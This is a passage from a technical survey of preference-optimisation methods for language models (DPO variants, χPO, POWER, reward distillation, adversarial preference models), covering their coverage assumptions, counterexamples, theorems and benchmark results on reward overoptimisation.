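Cen and colleagues prove an offline bound for linear rewards that shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$ if the data have good enough coverage. But the bound also contains $\kappa_D$, which depends on the policy that training produces and measures how far that policy's average features are from the calibration policy's in directions that the data cover poorly. If the comparisons leave one feature direction untested, the general upper limit on $\kappa_D^2$ grows in proportion to $N$, and the bound becomes useless. The theorem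 is therefore weaker than a true single-policy guarantee.

The offline experiment used ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Pairing the correct answer to each of 1,119 training questions with three wrong ones gave 3,357 comparisons, and the test set had 1,172 other questions. The models were Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and Flan-T5-XL. DPO's accuracy declined as training continued towards 3,000 steps, while VPO's held up. VPO also did significantly better than identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss that penalises deviation from a fixed margin.

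The calibration policy in this test was the correct answer itself, so VPO was partly trained by supervision on the right letter. That is an unusually good calibration policy, and the result is little evidence of how VPO would perform on open-ended responses, where the preferred response may only be the better of two poor ones. VPO also lost less reward than plain maximum likelihood, averaged over 50 runs, in a simulated problem with ten possible responses and the reference policy as the calibration policy.

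The online results were closer. On summarisation, optimistic VPO won 45.0% of its comparisons with online DPO and lost 40.7%. On AlpacaEval 2, its best length-adjusted win rate over three rounds of training was 22.5%, against 22.2% for iterative DPO. After the third round, however, iterative DPO was slightly ahead.

### Distilling a family of reward models

Fisch and colleagues keep an explicit reward model but train the policy without reinforcement learning. They score pairs of responses with the reward model in advance, then fit the policy's implicit reward to the difference in scores:

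$$\mathcal L_{\text{distill}}(r,\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1|x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2|x)}{\pi_\theta(y_2|x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1|x)}\Big)^2\Big].$$

This is reward model distillation. The target is finite, so the loss does not push the margin to infinity, whereas DPO's loss does when a pair has a single label. The pairs don't need preference labels. If they cover all possible responses and the policy class is unrestricted, minimising the loss gives the same policy as solving the KL-regularised problem for that reward.

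The pessimistic version starts from several reward models $r_1,\dots,r_k$ and seeks the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over the reference policy. In practice it minimises

$$\min_i\ \mathcal L_{\text{distill}}(r_i,\theta)+\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

The second term is again a supervised loss, with the reference policy as the baseline. The pessimism comes from the KL term, which favours whichever reward model requires the smallest departure from the reference policy. The first term may look optimistic by itself, because it fits the reward model that the policy already matches best. Fisch and colleagues also test the KL term with the ordinary DPO loss, without distillation. This variant, p-DPO, has the same loss as offline VPO with the reference policy as its calibration policy.

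Their main experiment tests the effect of a known length bias in the training data. They trained an "oracle" reward model on human comparisons of summaries and used it to relabel the data. They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs, varying how often the longer summary won from 20% to 80%. In the full relabelled data, the longer summary won 61% of the time, so a set in which it wins only 20% of the time teaches a misleading preference for short summaries. The policies and reward models started from PaLM 2-XS. They trained the ensemble's five reward models on subsets with different length biases.

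All the distillation methods beat DPO and IPO when the longer summary won no more than half the time, and the ensemble generally did best in these cases. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, distilling a single reward model worked best. The ensemble's success depended on how Fisch and colleagues built it. Policies trained on data favouring short summaries often ended up closest to a reward model that favoured long ones, and the ensemble included such a model only because the researchers knew which bias to vary. An ensemble of checkpoints from one training run brought no gain.

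Without an artificial bias, the differences between methods were small. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, the win rate against the supervised model was 65.8% for the ensemble method, 65.6% for single-model distillation and 64.2% for DPO. In direct comparisons with DPO, the ensemble method won 49.7% and lost 46.9%, while single-model distillation and DPO each won 48.2%. In the summarisation experiment, p-DPO did not outperform the distillation methods. The explicit reward model therefore seems to have contributed more than the supervised term.

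### The swap needs convexity

Liu and colleagues' guarantee for the max-min problem holds for general reward classes, but the combined loss solves the min-max problem. The two problems are equivalent if the reward class is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members (the paper's formal condition is slightly weaker). Linear rewards satisfy this condition. For a class of neural policies, convexity would require that for any two networks, the class also contains a network whose probabilities are proportional to the geometric mean of theirs. A fixed architecture does not guarantee this.

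For example, suppose there are two responses, the reference policy gives each a probability of one half, and the possible rewards are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The policy with the best worst-case value is the reference policy, whose worst-case advantage is zero. If the reward is chosen first, the best policy puts nearly all its probability on one response. At $\beta=0.1$, that policy's worst-case value in the max-min problem is about $-0.57$. If the class also contained the average reward, $(0.5,0.5)$, that reward would solve the min-max problem, and the best policy for it would be the reference policy. Fisch and colleagues state their theorem on pessimistic distillation for a finite set of reward models. This example contradicts it, so their result also needs convexity.

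Huang and colleagues construct a counterexample with data to show this difficulty. It has two prompts, and the $n$ comparisons use responses drawn from the reference policy, which is also the baseline. The four responses to one of the prompts are as follows.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Rival reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_0$ | $1/2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $a_1$ | $1/(2n)$ | 1 | 0 |
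| $a_2$ | $1/(2n)$ | 0 | 1 |
| $a_3$ | the rest | 0 | 0 |

The policy that always chooses $a_0$ has a concentrability coefficient of only 2, so a method with a single-policy guarantee should come close to matching it. But $a_1$ and $a_2$ are so rare that, with probability at least 6%, neither appears in the data for any prompt. Both rewards then fit the labels equally well. The supervised term doesn't distinguish them either, because the two resulting policies differ only by swapping $a_1$ and $a_2$, which the baseline treats alike. The combined loss is therefore equal for both, and training may return the policy for the rival reward. With $n=1{,}000$ and $\beta=0.05$, that policy picks $a_2$, which has zero reward, 96% of the time.

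The max-min policy would mostly choose $a_0$, which earns 0.5 under either reward. If the class included the average of the two rewards, the policy from the combined loss would also choose $a_0$, with probability 99.8%. Raising $\eta$ does not help, because the supervised term is tied as well.

Raising $\beta$ prevents the large bet on $a_2$, but it makes the policy respond too weakly to real differences in reward. On the other prompt, $a_0$ is slightly better than the rest under both rewards, by an amount that shrinks as $n$ grows. Once $\beta$ is at least $1/(2\log n)$, the policy chooses $a_0$ there at most two thirds of the time. The resulting lower bound on the loss falls only like $1/\log n$, so increasing $n$ from a thousand comparisons to a million halves it, whereas a loss proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ would fall by a factor of about 32.

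This rules out a general single-policy guarantee for DPO with a supervised loss. It doesn't show that language models fail in this way, since the example allows only two reward functions and a large network can represent many compromises between them. Huang and colleagues note with some surprise that the objection doesn't apply to the online version of VPO. An optimistic method maximises over both the reward and the policy, so the order doesn't matter.

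### Choosing the baseline

The guarantee also requires the data to cover the baseline policy. Barla and colleagues object that developers often have no such policy, as with UltraFeedback. The objection is strongest when the baseline is the reference policy, which may favour responses that rarely occur in the data.

It is weaker when the baseline consists of the recorded winners. The supervised loss needs only samples from the baseline, which the dataset provides. If both responses in each pair come independently from the data policy, no response is more than twice as likely among the winners as in the data overall, so the data cover the winners well. However, the theory assumes an exact average over the baseline, and a typical dataset has only one winner per prompt.

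A baseline can have good coverage and still be a poor one to imitate. The supervised term raises the probability of the winning response even when both responses in the comparison are bad. Olmo 3 showed that even strong winners can be poor responses to imitate, so a large supervised weight could undo part of what DPO gains.

The published gains over DPO do not show whether the term works through pessimism. None of the experiments measured coverage or checked the convexity condition, and imitating good responses could alone raise scores and delay their decline. A useful control would add the same amount of supervised training on responses that the comparisons do not cover. RPO is easier to justify in practice, because DPO already computes the winner's log-probability and the extra term therefore adds no computation to a training step.

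## Penalising large probability ratios

The guarantee for DPO with a supervised loss needs a convex reward class, which a neural network of fixed size does not provide. Huang and colleagues avoid this condition by replacing the KL divergence penalty with a divergence that rises much faster when a policy makes rare responses common. Their method, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), changes one line of DPO.

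### How far each penalty lets a probability rise

Let $\rho(y)=\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ again be the factor by which a policy changes a response's probability. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, a KL penalty caps this factor at $e^{R/\beta}$.

Huang and colleagues' penalty gives $r(y)=\beta\,(\rho(y)+\log\rho(y))+\text{constant}$, as shown below. The average of $\rho$ over the reference policy's responses is always 1, so some response has a ratio of at most 1. No other response's reward can exceed that one's by more than $R$, which gives $\rho+\log\rho\le 1+R/\beta$, so no ratio can exceed $1+R/\beta$. A KL penalty gives the same formula without the $\rho(y)$ term, so its cap is exponential in $R/\beta$. For $R=1$, the two caps are as follows.

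| $\beta$ | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 21 |

Large ratios do harm only if the fitted reward is wrong. Suppose a response has a reference probability of one in a million, and the fitted reward wrongly gives it 1 point and every other response 0. At $\beta=0.05$, the KL-penalised policy chooses this response 99.8% of the time, while the chi-squared version chooses it about 18 times in a million.

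The cap also applies to rare responses that are good, so the method gives up some possible improvement. The restriction is severe for long responses. A cap of 21 on a 100-token response allows the average token's probability to rise by only about 3%.

### Why chi-squared divergence measures the risk

When the reference policy wrote the recorded responses, a policy's chi-squared divergence from it is $D=C^\pi-1$, where $C^\pi$ is the concentrability coefficient. Reward errors grow by a factor of up to $\sqrt{C^\pi}$ when the learner moves from the data to the policy, so a penalty on $D$ charges the policy for the very quantity that magnifies errors. Let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square error in the fitted reward gap between two reference responses. Huang and colleagues set the penalty at $\beta D/2$, and for every policy

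$$\varepsilon\sqrt{1+D}-\frac{\beta}{2}D\ \le\ \varepsilon+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}.$$

A policy's penalised estimate can exceed its true advantage over the reference policy by at most the left-hand side. The possible error grows with the square root of $D$, so the penalty, which grows linearly in $D$, eventually exceeds it. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\beta=0.05$, the right-hand side is 0.011, and this bound holds even for policies the data barely cover.

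A KL penalty gives no such protection. A one-point error on the one-in-a-million response adds only about 0.001 to $\varepsilon$, so the labels hardly reveal it. A policy that always chooses this response has a KL divergence of $\log 10^6\approx 13.8$, and the penalty offsets the error only if $\beta$ is at least 0.072. The chi-squared penalty offsets it at $\beta=0.000002$. In general, a KL penalty needs $\beta\ge 1/\log(1/q)$ to offset a one-point error on a response with reference probability $q$. This threshold falls very slowly as $q$ shrinks, and a $\beta$ that large also makes the policy respond weakly to real differences in reward. (If the goal is the KL-regularised value and not the reward itself, a KL penalty alone can be enough.)

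Like the KL penalty, the chi-squared penalty uses a response's reference probability in place of the number of times it appears in the data. A response with reference probability $q$ should appear about $2Nq$ times in $N$ comparisons of responses sampled from the reference policy.

### From the penalty to the loss

DPO works because one can recover the reward from the optimal policy. This is not always possible with a pure chi-squared penalty, because the optimal policy can give a response a probability of exactly zero. Suppose two responses have equal reference probabilities and $\beta=0.1$. The better response gets all the probability once its reward is 0.2 higher, so a reward difference of 0.3 gives the same policy as a difference of 1.

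Huang and colleagues therefore add a KL term with the same weight. Together the two penalties equal $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[f(\rho)]$ with

$$f(z)=\tfrac12(z-1)^2+z\log z,\qquad f'(z)=z+\log z.$$

Maximising the expected reward minus this penalty, with the probabilities constrained to sum to 1, gives $r(x,y)=\beta f'(\rho(x,y))+\lambda(x)$ for every response. The logarithm goes to minus infinity as $\rho$ approaches zero, so no probability reaches zero and different reward gaps always lead to different policies. The constant $\lambda(x)$ depends only on the prompt and cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, as $\beta\log Z(x)$ does in DPO. Writing $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ for the winner's and loser's ratios, the two losses on one comparison are

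$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{DPO:}\quad &-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho_w-\beta\log\rho_l\big)\\
\chi\text{PO:}\quad &-\log\sigma\Big(\mathrm{clip}_{2R}\big[\beta(\rho_w+\log\rho_w)-\beta(\rho_l+\log\rho_l)\big]\Big)
\end{aligned}
$$

χPO converts a probability ratio $z$ into a reward using the link function $z+\log z$. When the ratio is near zero, the added $z$ has little effect and χPO behaves like DPO. At a ratio of 10, a 1% rise in probability adds eleven times as much implicit reward as it does in DPO, so the policy can fit the same label with a much smaller change.

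The clip keeps the margin between $-2R$ and $2R$. True reward gaps never exceed $R$, so fitting a wider margin is unnecessary. A pair stops contributing to the gradient once its margin passes $2R$.

### The theorem and the choice of beta

Huang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the χPO policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies the following bound against every comparator $\pi^\star$ at once, up to a constant factor:

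$$V(\pi^\star)-V(\hat\pi)\ \lesssim\ \varepsilon_N\sqrt{C^{\pi^\star}}+\beta\,C^{\pi^\star}+\frac{\varepsilon_N^2}{\beta},\qquad
\varepsilon_N=B\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}}.$$

Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class and $B$ is the largest gap between two implicit rewards for the same prompt. The bound depends on the comparator's coefficient but not the all-policy coefficient, and it doesn't require convexity. Like other guarantees for ranking data, it contains a factor exponential in the reward range.

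The proof uses the three-term argument for pessimistic learners. Its main step shows that $\hat\pi$ maximises the penalised objective under its own implicit reward, so the method remains pessimistic even without a separate reward model. The term $\beta C^{\pi^\star}$ comes from penalising the comparator, and $\varepsilon_N^2/\beta$ bounds the contribution from overestimating the learned policy.

The theorem makes four assumptions:

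- The reference policy generated both responses in every comparison.
- The labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, with rewards between 0 and $R$.
- The policy class contains the optimal policy for the penalised objective under the true reward.
- The gap $B$ is finite, and small enough for the bound to be useful.

The second assumption is essential. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can have a single-policy guarantee for general preference models, even if the learner knows that the true model is one of two candidates. The fourth assumption is hard to ensure with a neural network, because the clip limits margins only on recorded pairs. Huang and colleagues also analyse a two-step version, which fits an explicit reward model and then trains the policy by reinforcement learning with a smoothed chi-squared penalty. That version needs no bound on $B$, because a developer can cap the reward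 model's output.

The best choice is $\beta=\varepsilon_N/\sqrt{C^{\pi^\star}}$, which makes all three terms equal to $\varepsilon_N\sqrt{C^{\pi^\star}}$. But it requires knowing how well the data cover $\pi^\star$, which is itself unknown. Setting $\beta=\varepsilon_N$ avoids this problem but makes the bound proportional to $C^{\pi^\star}$ instead of its square root. This makes the bound larger by a factor of 1.4 when the coefficient is 2 and by a factor of 10 when it is 100. When the policies come from a class of bounded rewards, a single $\beta$ achieves the better bound for all comparators at once, but it depends on the true rewards, and Huang and colleagues do not know how to find it from data.

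### A problem on which no beta rescues DPO

The counterexample to DPO with a supervised loss also distinguishes χPO from plain DPO. When the $n$ comparisons omit the two rare responses, both methods may fit the rival reward, which makes the worthless $a_2$ look better than the safe $a_0$.

With $n=1{,}000$ and $\beta=0.05$, DPO then nearly always chooses $a_2$, whereas χPO chooses $a_0$ 99.4% of the time and $a_2$ 0.5%. DPO also makes every response in the data less likely, cutting the probability of $a_0$ from 50% to 4%. Developers also see preferred responses become less likely in practice.

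DPO's policy gives $a_2$ weight $e^{1/\beta}/(2n)$ and $a_0$ weight $e^{1/(2\beta)}/2$, so $a_0$ is more likely than $a_2$ only if $\beta$ exceeds $1/(2\log n)$. In χPO, the probability of $a_2$ is at most $(1+1/\beta)/(2n)$, which is still small at $\beta=1/\sqrt n$. This smaller $\beta$ also lets the policy act on $a_0$'s slight advantage on the second prompt.

A policy's regret is the value of always choosing $a_0$ minus the policy's value. The table gives the regret averaged over the two prompts when the data omit both rare responses and training returns the wrong reward.

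| Comparisons | DPO with its best $\beta$ | χPO with $\beta=1/\sqrt n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.010 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0057 | 0.00006 |

At a million comparisons, about 90% of DPO's regret comes from the second prompt, and that part falls at a rate of only $1/\log n$. The theorem guarantees that χPO's regret falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$.

Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, object that the example works only if training changes the probabilities of responses it never samples. Gradient descent would not do this if each response had its own parameter. In a language model, all responses share parameters, so training on the recorded responses also changes the probabilities of the others. Whether it changes them in the way the example requires has to be tested empirically.

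### Results on summarisation

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on TL;DR, a dataset of human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The reference policy was a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, fine-tuned on example summaries. The training set had 92,900 comparisons. GPT-4o judged the final model's summaries of 512 posts against those in the fine-tuning data. The table shows win rates in per cent, with standard errors over three random seeds.

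| Epochs | χPO, $\beta=0.05$ | DPO, $\beta=0.05$ | χPO, $\beta=0.005$ | DPO, $\beta=0.005$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

DPO and χPO tied after one epoch at $\beta=0.05$, a standard setting for DPO. χPO did better with longer training or a weaker penalty. After four epochs at $\beta=0.005$, DPO won 0.5% of comparisons, while χPO won 51.6%. During two epochs of training, DPO peaked after about half an epoch and then declined, whereas χPO improved and levelled off.

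χPO did not eliminate overoptimisation, though. At $\beta=0.05$, its win rate fell from 56.1% after two epochs to 48.0% after four. It held up better at $\beta=0.005$, which is the reverse of what a stronger penalty should produce.

χPO also had two advantages in the comparison. At the same $\beta$, its total penalty is stronger because it adds a chi-squared penalty to DPO's KL penalty. Its policy did stay much closer to the reference policy in KL divergence, but Huang and colleagues did not test whether DPO with a larger $\beta$ would do as well. They also tuned χPO's link function, while DPO had no comparable extra setting.

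Probability ratios for whole summaries can be enormous and make training unstable, so Huang and colleagues replaced $z+\log z$ with $z^{\alpha}+\gamma\log z$ and limited the exponent for numerical safety. They tried $\alpha$ of 1/4 or 1 and $\gamma$ of 0.1 or 1. Five of the six settings in the table apparently used $\alpha=1/4$, which turns a ratio of 13,800 into about 11. This choice corresponds to a divergence that lies between KL and chi-squared. Huang and colleagues expect a similar theorem to hold for it with a slower rate, but do not write out the proof.

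The experiment also departs from the theorem's first assumption. The summary comparisons date from 2020 and the Pythia models from 2023, so the reference policy cannot have written the summaries that people compared. The results therefore show that the method can work when the theorem's assumptions don't hold, but they do not test the theory.

### When one unlucky label misleads the method

Rashidinejad and Tian study what can go wrong when the comparisons come from another source. Their example has three responses and a reference policy that is already the best in its class.

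| Response | True reward | Reference probability | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 42% | nearly all, against response 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 42% | nearly all, against response 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 16% | about one, against response 1 |

With probability at least $1/e$, response 3 appears in exactly one comparison. It then has a 27% chance of winning, so the chance of a single misleading label is at least 10%, however large the dataset. The learner already has the correct parameters for responses 1 and 2 and only has to determine the third. If response 3 wins, that label is the only evidence about it, and DPO raises the response's probability to the highest value the policy class allows. χPO does the same for any $\beta$ up to 1/3. Each response ends up with a probability of one third, and training therefore lowers the policy's value from 0.84 to 0.67. IPO fails on a variant in which response 2 is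 also bad and the reference policy is uniform.

This result does not contradict the theorem, as Rashidinejad and Tian acknowledge, because the reference policy did not produce the data. If it had, response 3 would make up about 16% of the recorded responses, or roughly 310 of the 2,000 in a dataset of 1,000 comparisons, and one chance win would have little effect. χPO treats response 3 as well covered because its reference probability is 16%, but in this example the data barely cover it. If response 3 were as rare under the reference policy as it is in the data, the cap on the ratio would limit its final probability to $(1+1/\beta)/(2N)$, which is 0.55% for $N=1{,}000$ and $\beta=0.1$.

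Developers can satisfy the assumption by sampling responses from the starting model and having them labelled before training begins. They cannot do this when they reuse a public dataset, which is common in practice. They then need a method that does not depend on the reference policy to measure coverage. PEPO is one such method, and it beat χPO on UltraFeedback.

A good response can also lose a comparison by chance. Suppose response 3 is the only good one, the starting model chooses it 58% of the time, and it loses its only comparison. DPO, DPO with a supervised loss, and χPO all cut its probability to one third. A guarantee relative to well-covered policies gives no protection here, because the data do not cover the starting model's own best response.

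### POWER and dynamic labels

Rashidinejad and Tian address the two accidents separately. For the first, they start from the max-min problem of Liu and colleagues, in which the policy maximises its worst-case advantage over a baseline, and replace the KL penalty with a bonus for weighted entropy,

$$H_w(\pi)=-\sum_y w(y)\,\pi(y|x)\log\pi(y|x).$$

The bonus favours policies that spread their probability widely, and it makes no reference to the starting model. The weight they recommend is $w(y)=1/|y|$, where $|y|$ is the response's length in tokens. With equal weights, the error bound would grow in proportion to the length of responses. With this choice, it grows only with the logarithm. Swapping the maximum and minimum, as Liu and colleagues do, gives the loss of a method called POWER:

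$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)+1}{|y_w|}-\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)+1}{|y_l|}\right]\right)-\eta\beta\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{|y_w|}.$$

The exact max-min solution has a single-policy guarantee and does not require the data to come from the reference policy. Swapping the max and min again requires a condition close to convexity, so POWER has the same theoretical weakness as DPO with a supervised loss.

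In the three-response example, POWER finds the best policy for any $\beta$ once $\eta$ exceeds roughly $5/N$. It does so because of the supervised term. Response 3 wins only one of $N$ comparisons, so imitating the winners pulls its probability down towards $1/N$. The same calculation works for DPO with a supervised loss, so this result is not evidence for weighted entropy in particular.

POWER still fails when a good, rarely compared response loses. For this case, Rashidinejad and Tian let the labels change during training. The label $l$ for a pair starts at 1. At every step, the policy moves towards the label and the label moves towards the policy's current prediction, at a speed $\gamma$. Let $d$ be the policy's margin for the pair, $\mu$ the share of all comparisons devoted to it and $\alpha$ the learning rate. For a pair whose recorded winner always won, the changes are proportional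 to

$$\dot d=\alpha\mu\,\big(l-\sigma(d)\big),\qquad \dot l=-\gamma\,\big(l-\sigma(d)\big).$$

If the pair is rare, $\alpha\mu$ is much smaller than $\gamma$, so the label reaches the policy's prediction before the prediction has changed much. The prediction reaches the label first if the pair is common. When the two speeds are equal and the policy starts with a predicted win rate of 50%, the label and the prediction meet at about 60%. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that margins on sufficiently rare pairs stay close to their starting values, while predictions for common pairs converge to the observed win rates.

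The proof treats each pair in isolation. In a language-model dataset, almost every pair occurs once, so $\mu$ is nearly the same for all of them. But the model learns some labels faster than others, depending on how many similar examples the data contain. Dynamic labels may still help for that reason, but the theorem does not cover this effect.

### What the remedy achieved

Rashidinejad and Tian tested the methods on Llama 3 8B models with prompts from two datasets, HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 comparisons) and UltraFeedback (about 61,000). In one set-up they used the existing responses, and in the other they sampled new responses from the starting model and used a reward model to pick the best and worst. The table gives length-adjusted win rates (%) against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2. SimPO is a variant of DPO that omits the reference policy and averages log-probabilities over response length.

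| Data | Start | DPO | χPO | SimPO | POWER | POWER with dynamic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, existing responses | 8.0 | 18.5 | 11.1 | 25.4 | 29.6 | 31.5 |
| UltraFeedback, existing responses | 4.8 | 22.5 | 13.2 | 24.4 | 23.7 | 27.0 |
| HelpSteer2 prompts, sampled responses | 33.4 | 40.9 | 42.1 | 43.2 | 43.5 | 47.2 |
| UltraFeedback prompts, sampled responses | 33.4 | 44.2 | 44.3 | 43.2 | 46.9 | 49.0 |

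χPO trails DPO by 7 to 9 points on existing responses and roughly matches it on sampled ones. This is the pattern one would expect if the method depends on the reference policy having written the data. The test may understate χPO, however, since it used the original link function and not the softer one that Huang and colleagues found more stable.

POWER with dynamic labels has the highest score in every row, but it was not the best on every benchmark. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, it scored 34.8% with sampled HelpSteer2 responses, while χPO scored 35.8%. On school mathematics problems, POWER with dynamic labels kept or improved the starting model's accuracy in all four set-ups, with gains of up to 7 points, whereas DPO with the existing HelpSteer2 responses lowered it from 37.1% to 32.5%.

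The SimPO column suggests that much of the lead over DPO has little to do with pessimism. SimPO has no pessimistic term, and Rashidinejad and Tian prove that it fails on their examples, yet it beats DPO in three of the four rows. POWER uses the same length averaging and also omits the reference policy. It scores between 0.7 points below SimPO and 4.2 points above it. Adding dynamic labels to POWER gives a more consistent gain of 1.9 to 3.7 points in each row.

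### Private and corrupted labels

The chi-squared penalty addresses gaps in coverage but assumes accurate labels. An attacker or a recording error may change some labels, and raters may want to keep their true preferences private. Randomised response, a standard way to protect raters' privacy, flips each label with a known probability $s$ before the developer sees it. *SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapts χPO to both corrupted and privatised labels by replacing its logarithmic loss with a square loss on probabilities.

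The label $z$ is $1$ if the first response won and $-1$ if it lost, and $h$ is its average before flipping. Flipping labels at random with probability $s$ shrinks this average to $(1-2s)h$. Multiplying each label by $c=1/(1-2s)$ restores the average to $h$, so the loss compares the policy's prediction of $h$ with $cz$. The correction makes the labels noisier. With 27% of labels flipped, $c$ is 2.16, and the learner needs about $c^2=4.7$ times as many comparisons for the same accuracy.

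Weng, He and Zhou (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, prove tighter bounds for the same algorithm. Suppose that a fraction $a$ of labels comes from an arbitrary source. If this corruption happens before the random flips, the regret is at most a constant times

$$\kappa\left(c\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}}+a\right),$$

where $\kappa$ is a single-policy concentrability coefficient. The earlier analysis had $\sqrt a$ in place of $a$, so for 1% corruption the second term falls from 0.1 to 0.01. More data shrink the first term but not the second.

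The order of the flips and the attack matters. If an attacker changes labels after the flips, the learner's correction multiplies the damage by $c$, and the second term becomes $ca$. If the attacker acts first, the flips shrink the damage and the correction then restores it to its original size.

Weng and colleagues show that the square loss is unnecessary when labels are privatised but not corrupted. The learner can keep χPO's logarithmic loss and adjust the predicted probabilities for the known flip rate $s$. If the policy implies a win probability $P$, the predicted probability of the observed label is $(1-s)P+s(1-P)$. Earlier work had obtained only weaker guarantees for maximum likelihood and had designed corrected losses to replace it. These bounds all assume that the reference policy generated the responses, so they do not cover the failure that a single unlucky label can cause when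 the responses come from another source.

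## Training against an adversarial reward or preference model

DPO with a supervised loss needs convexity because its derivation swaps the order of optimisation, so that the reward is chosen before the policy. A developer can avoid that swap by keeping the reward model as a separate network and training it alongside the policy. The developer trains the policy to score well and the reward model to score the current policy as low as the preference data allow. Zhan and colleagues suggested this alternating training as a practical version of their method. Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025) later developed it for language models in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* and extended it to preferences that no single score can represent.

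### Preferences as a game

Write $p(y,y')$ for a preference model's probability that $y$ beats $y'$, so that $p(y,y')=1-p(y',y)$. When preferences form a cycle, as in the earlier example of three raters, there is no best response, because any fixed choice usually loses to one of the others. What one can still compare is how policies do against each other. Let $p(\pi,\pi')$ be the average win rate of $\pi$ against $\pi'$. The goal is the policy whose lowest win rate against any opponent is highest:

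$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\pi'}\ p(\pi,\pi').$$

In the cyclic example, this policy picks each response a third of the time and wins 50% against every opponent. The game is symmetric, so 50% is always the best guarantee available, and the two players share an optimal policy, the Nash equilibrium. (Gupta and colleagues also give each player a KL penalty.)

The obvious way to add pessimism is to take a second minimum, over the set $\mathcal P$ of preference models whose loss on the labels is within some tolerance of the best fit:

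$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\pi'}\ \min_{p\in\mathcal P}\ p(\pi,\pi').$$

### How plain pessimism favours an untested response

Gupta and colleagues use an example with three responses to show that training against an adversarial reward or preference model can fail badly. The data establish that $y_1$ always beats $y_2$, but $y_3$ appears in no comparison, so its win rate against the others could be anything from 0 to 1. With no KL penalty, two opponents determine the outcome.

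- The opponent always plays $y_3$, and $y_3$ beats both other responses. The policy can win only by playing $y_3$ too, which gives it a win rate of $0.5\,\pi(y_3)$.
- The opponent always plays $y_1$, and $y_1$ beats both other responses. The policy's win rate is then $0.5\,\pi(y_1)$.

The lower of these is at most 0.25, and the policy reaches 0.25 only by playing $y_1$ and $y_3$ half the time each. Pessimism thus gives probability 0.5 to a response with no data. In the worst case, no other response ever beats $y_3$ when the opponent plays it, so the policy can be sure of winning some comparisons against it only by playing $y_3$ too, since any response wins half its comparisons with itself.

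If $y_3$ in fact always loses to $y_1$, this policy wins only 25% of comparisons against a policy that always chooses $y_1$. (Gupta and colleagues give $y_1$ a win rate of $1/2+\gamma/2$, where $\gamma$ is the probability that $y_1$ beats $y_3$. But $y_1$ ties with itself, so the correct figure is $1/4+\gamma/2$.) More untested responses make the problem worse. With 99 of them, the same calculation spreads the probability evenly over those 99 and $y_1$, so the policy picks an untested response 99% of the time. For a language model, almost every possible response is untested.

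Gupta and colleagues attribute the problem to general preferences, which can be cyclic. However, a Bradley-Terry reward gives the same result here. The reward of $y_3$ could be far above or far below that of $y_1$, and the same two opponents then limit the policy to 0.25. The problem arises because the opponent may choose any response. Earlier reward-based methods avoid it by comparing the policy with a fixed baseline that the data cover.

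### Restricting the opponent

The remedy is to limit the opponent to policies that the data cover. In the example the opponent can then play only $y_1$ or $y_2$, and the best policy always plays $y_1$.

For larger problems, Gupta and colleagues define a covered set with a coverage constant $C$. For any two policies $\pi,\pi'$ in the set and any two preference models $p_1,p_2$ in $\mathcal P$,

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\pi'}\big[(p_1-p_2)^2\big]\ \le\ C\;\mathbb E_{y,y'\sim\pi_{\text{data}}}\big[(p_1-p_2)^2\big].$$

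Two preference models that nearly agree on pairs from the data must also nearly agree on pairs from covered policies. A policy is covered if it makes no response more than $\sqrt C$ times as likely as the data policy does. Other policies may also be covered if the preference models generalise well.

The guarantee is that the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies, against every covered policy $\pi$,

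$$p^\star(\hat\pi,\pi)\ \ge\ \tfrac12-2\sqrt{C\varepsilon},$$

where $p^\star$ is the true preference model and $\varepsilon$ bounds the average absolute difference between any two models in $\mathcal P$ on pairs from the data. This is a weak bound as stated. With $C=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$ it falls below zero. An intermediate step of the proof gives the more useful $\tfrac12-\sqrt C\,s$, where $s$ is the largest root-mean-square difference. If $s=0.01$, the learned policy wins at least 40% against any covered policy at $C=100$.

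Huang and colleagues had proved that single-policy coverage is not enough for general preferences. This guarantee is compatible with their result because it does not apply to opponents outside the covered set. It also assumes that $\mathcal P$ contains the true preference model and that the policy class is convex, and its proof leaves out the KL penalties.

### Making the game trainable

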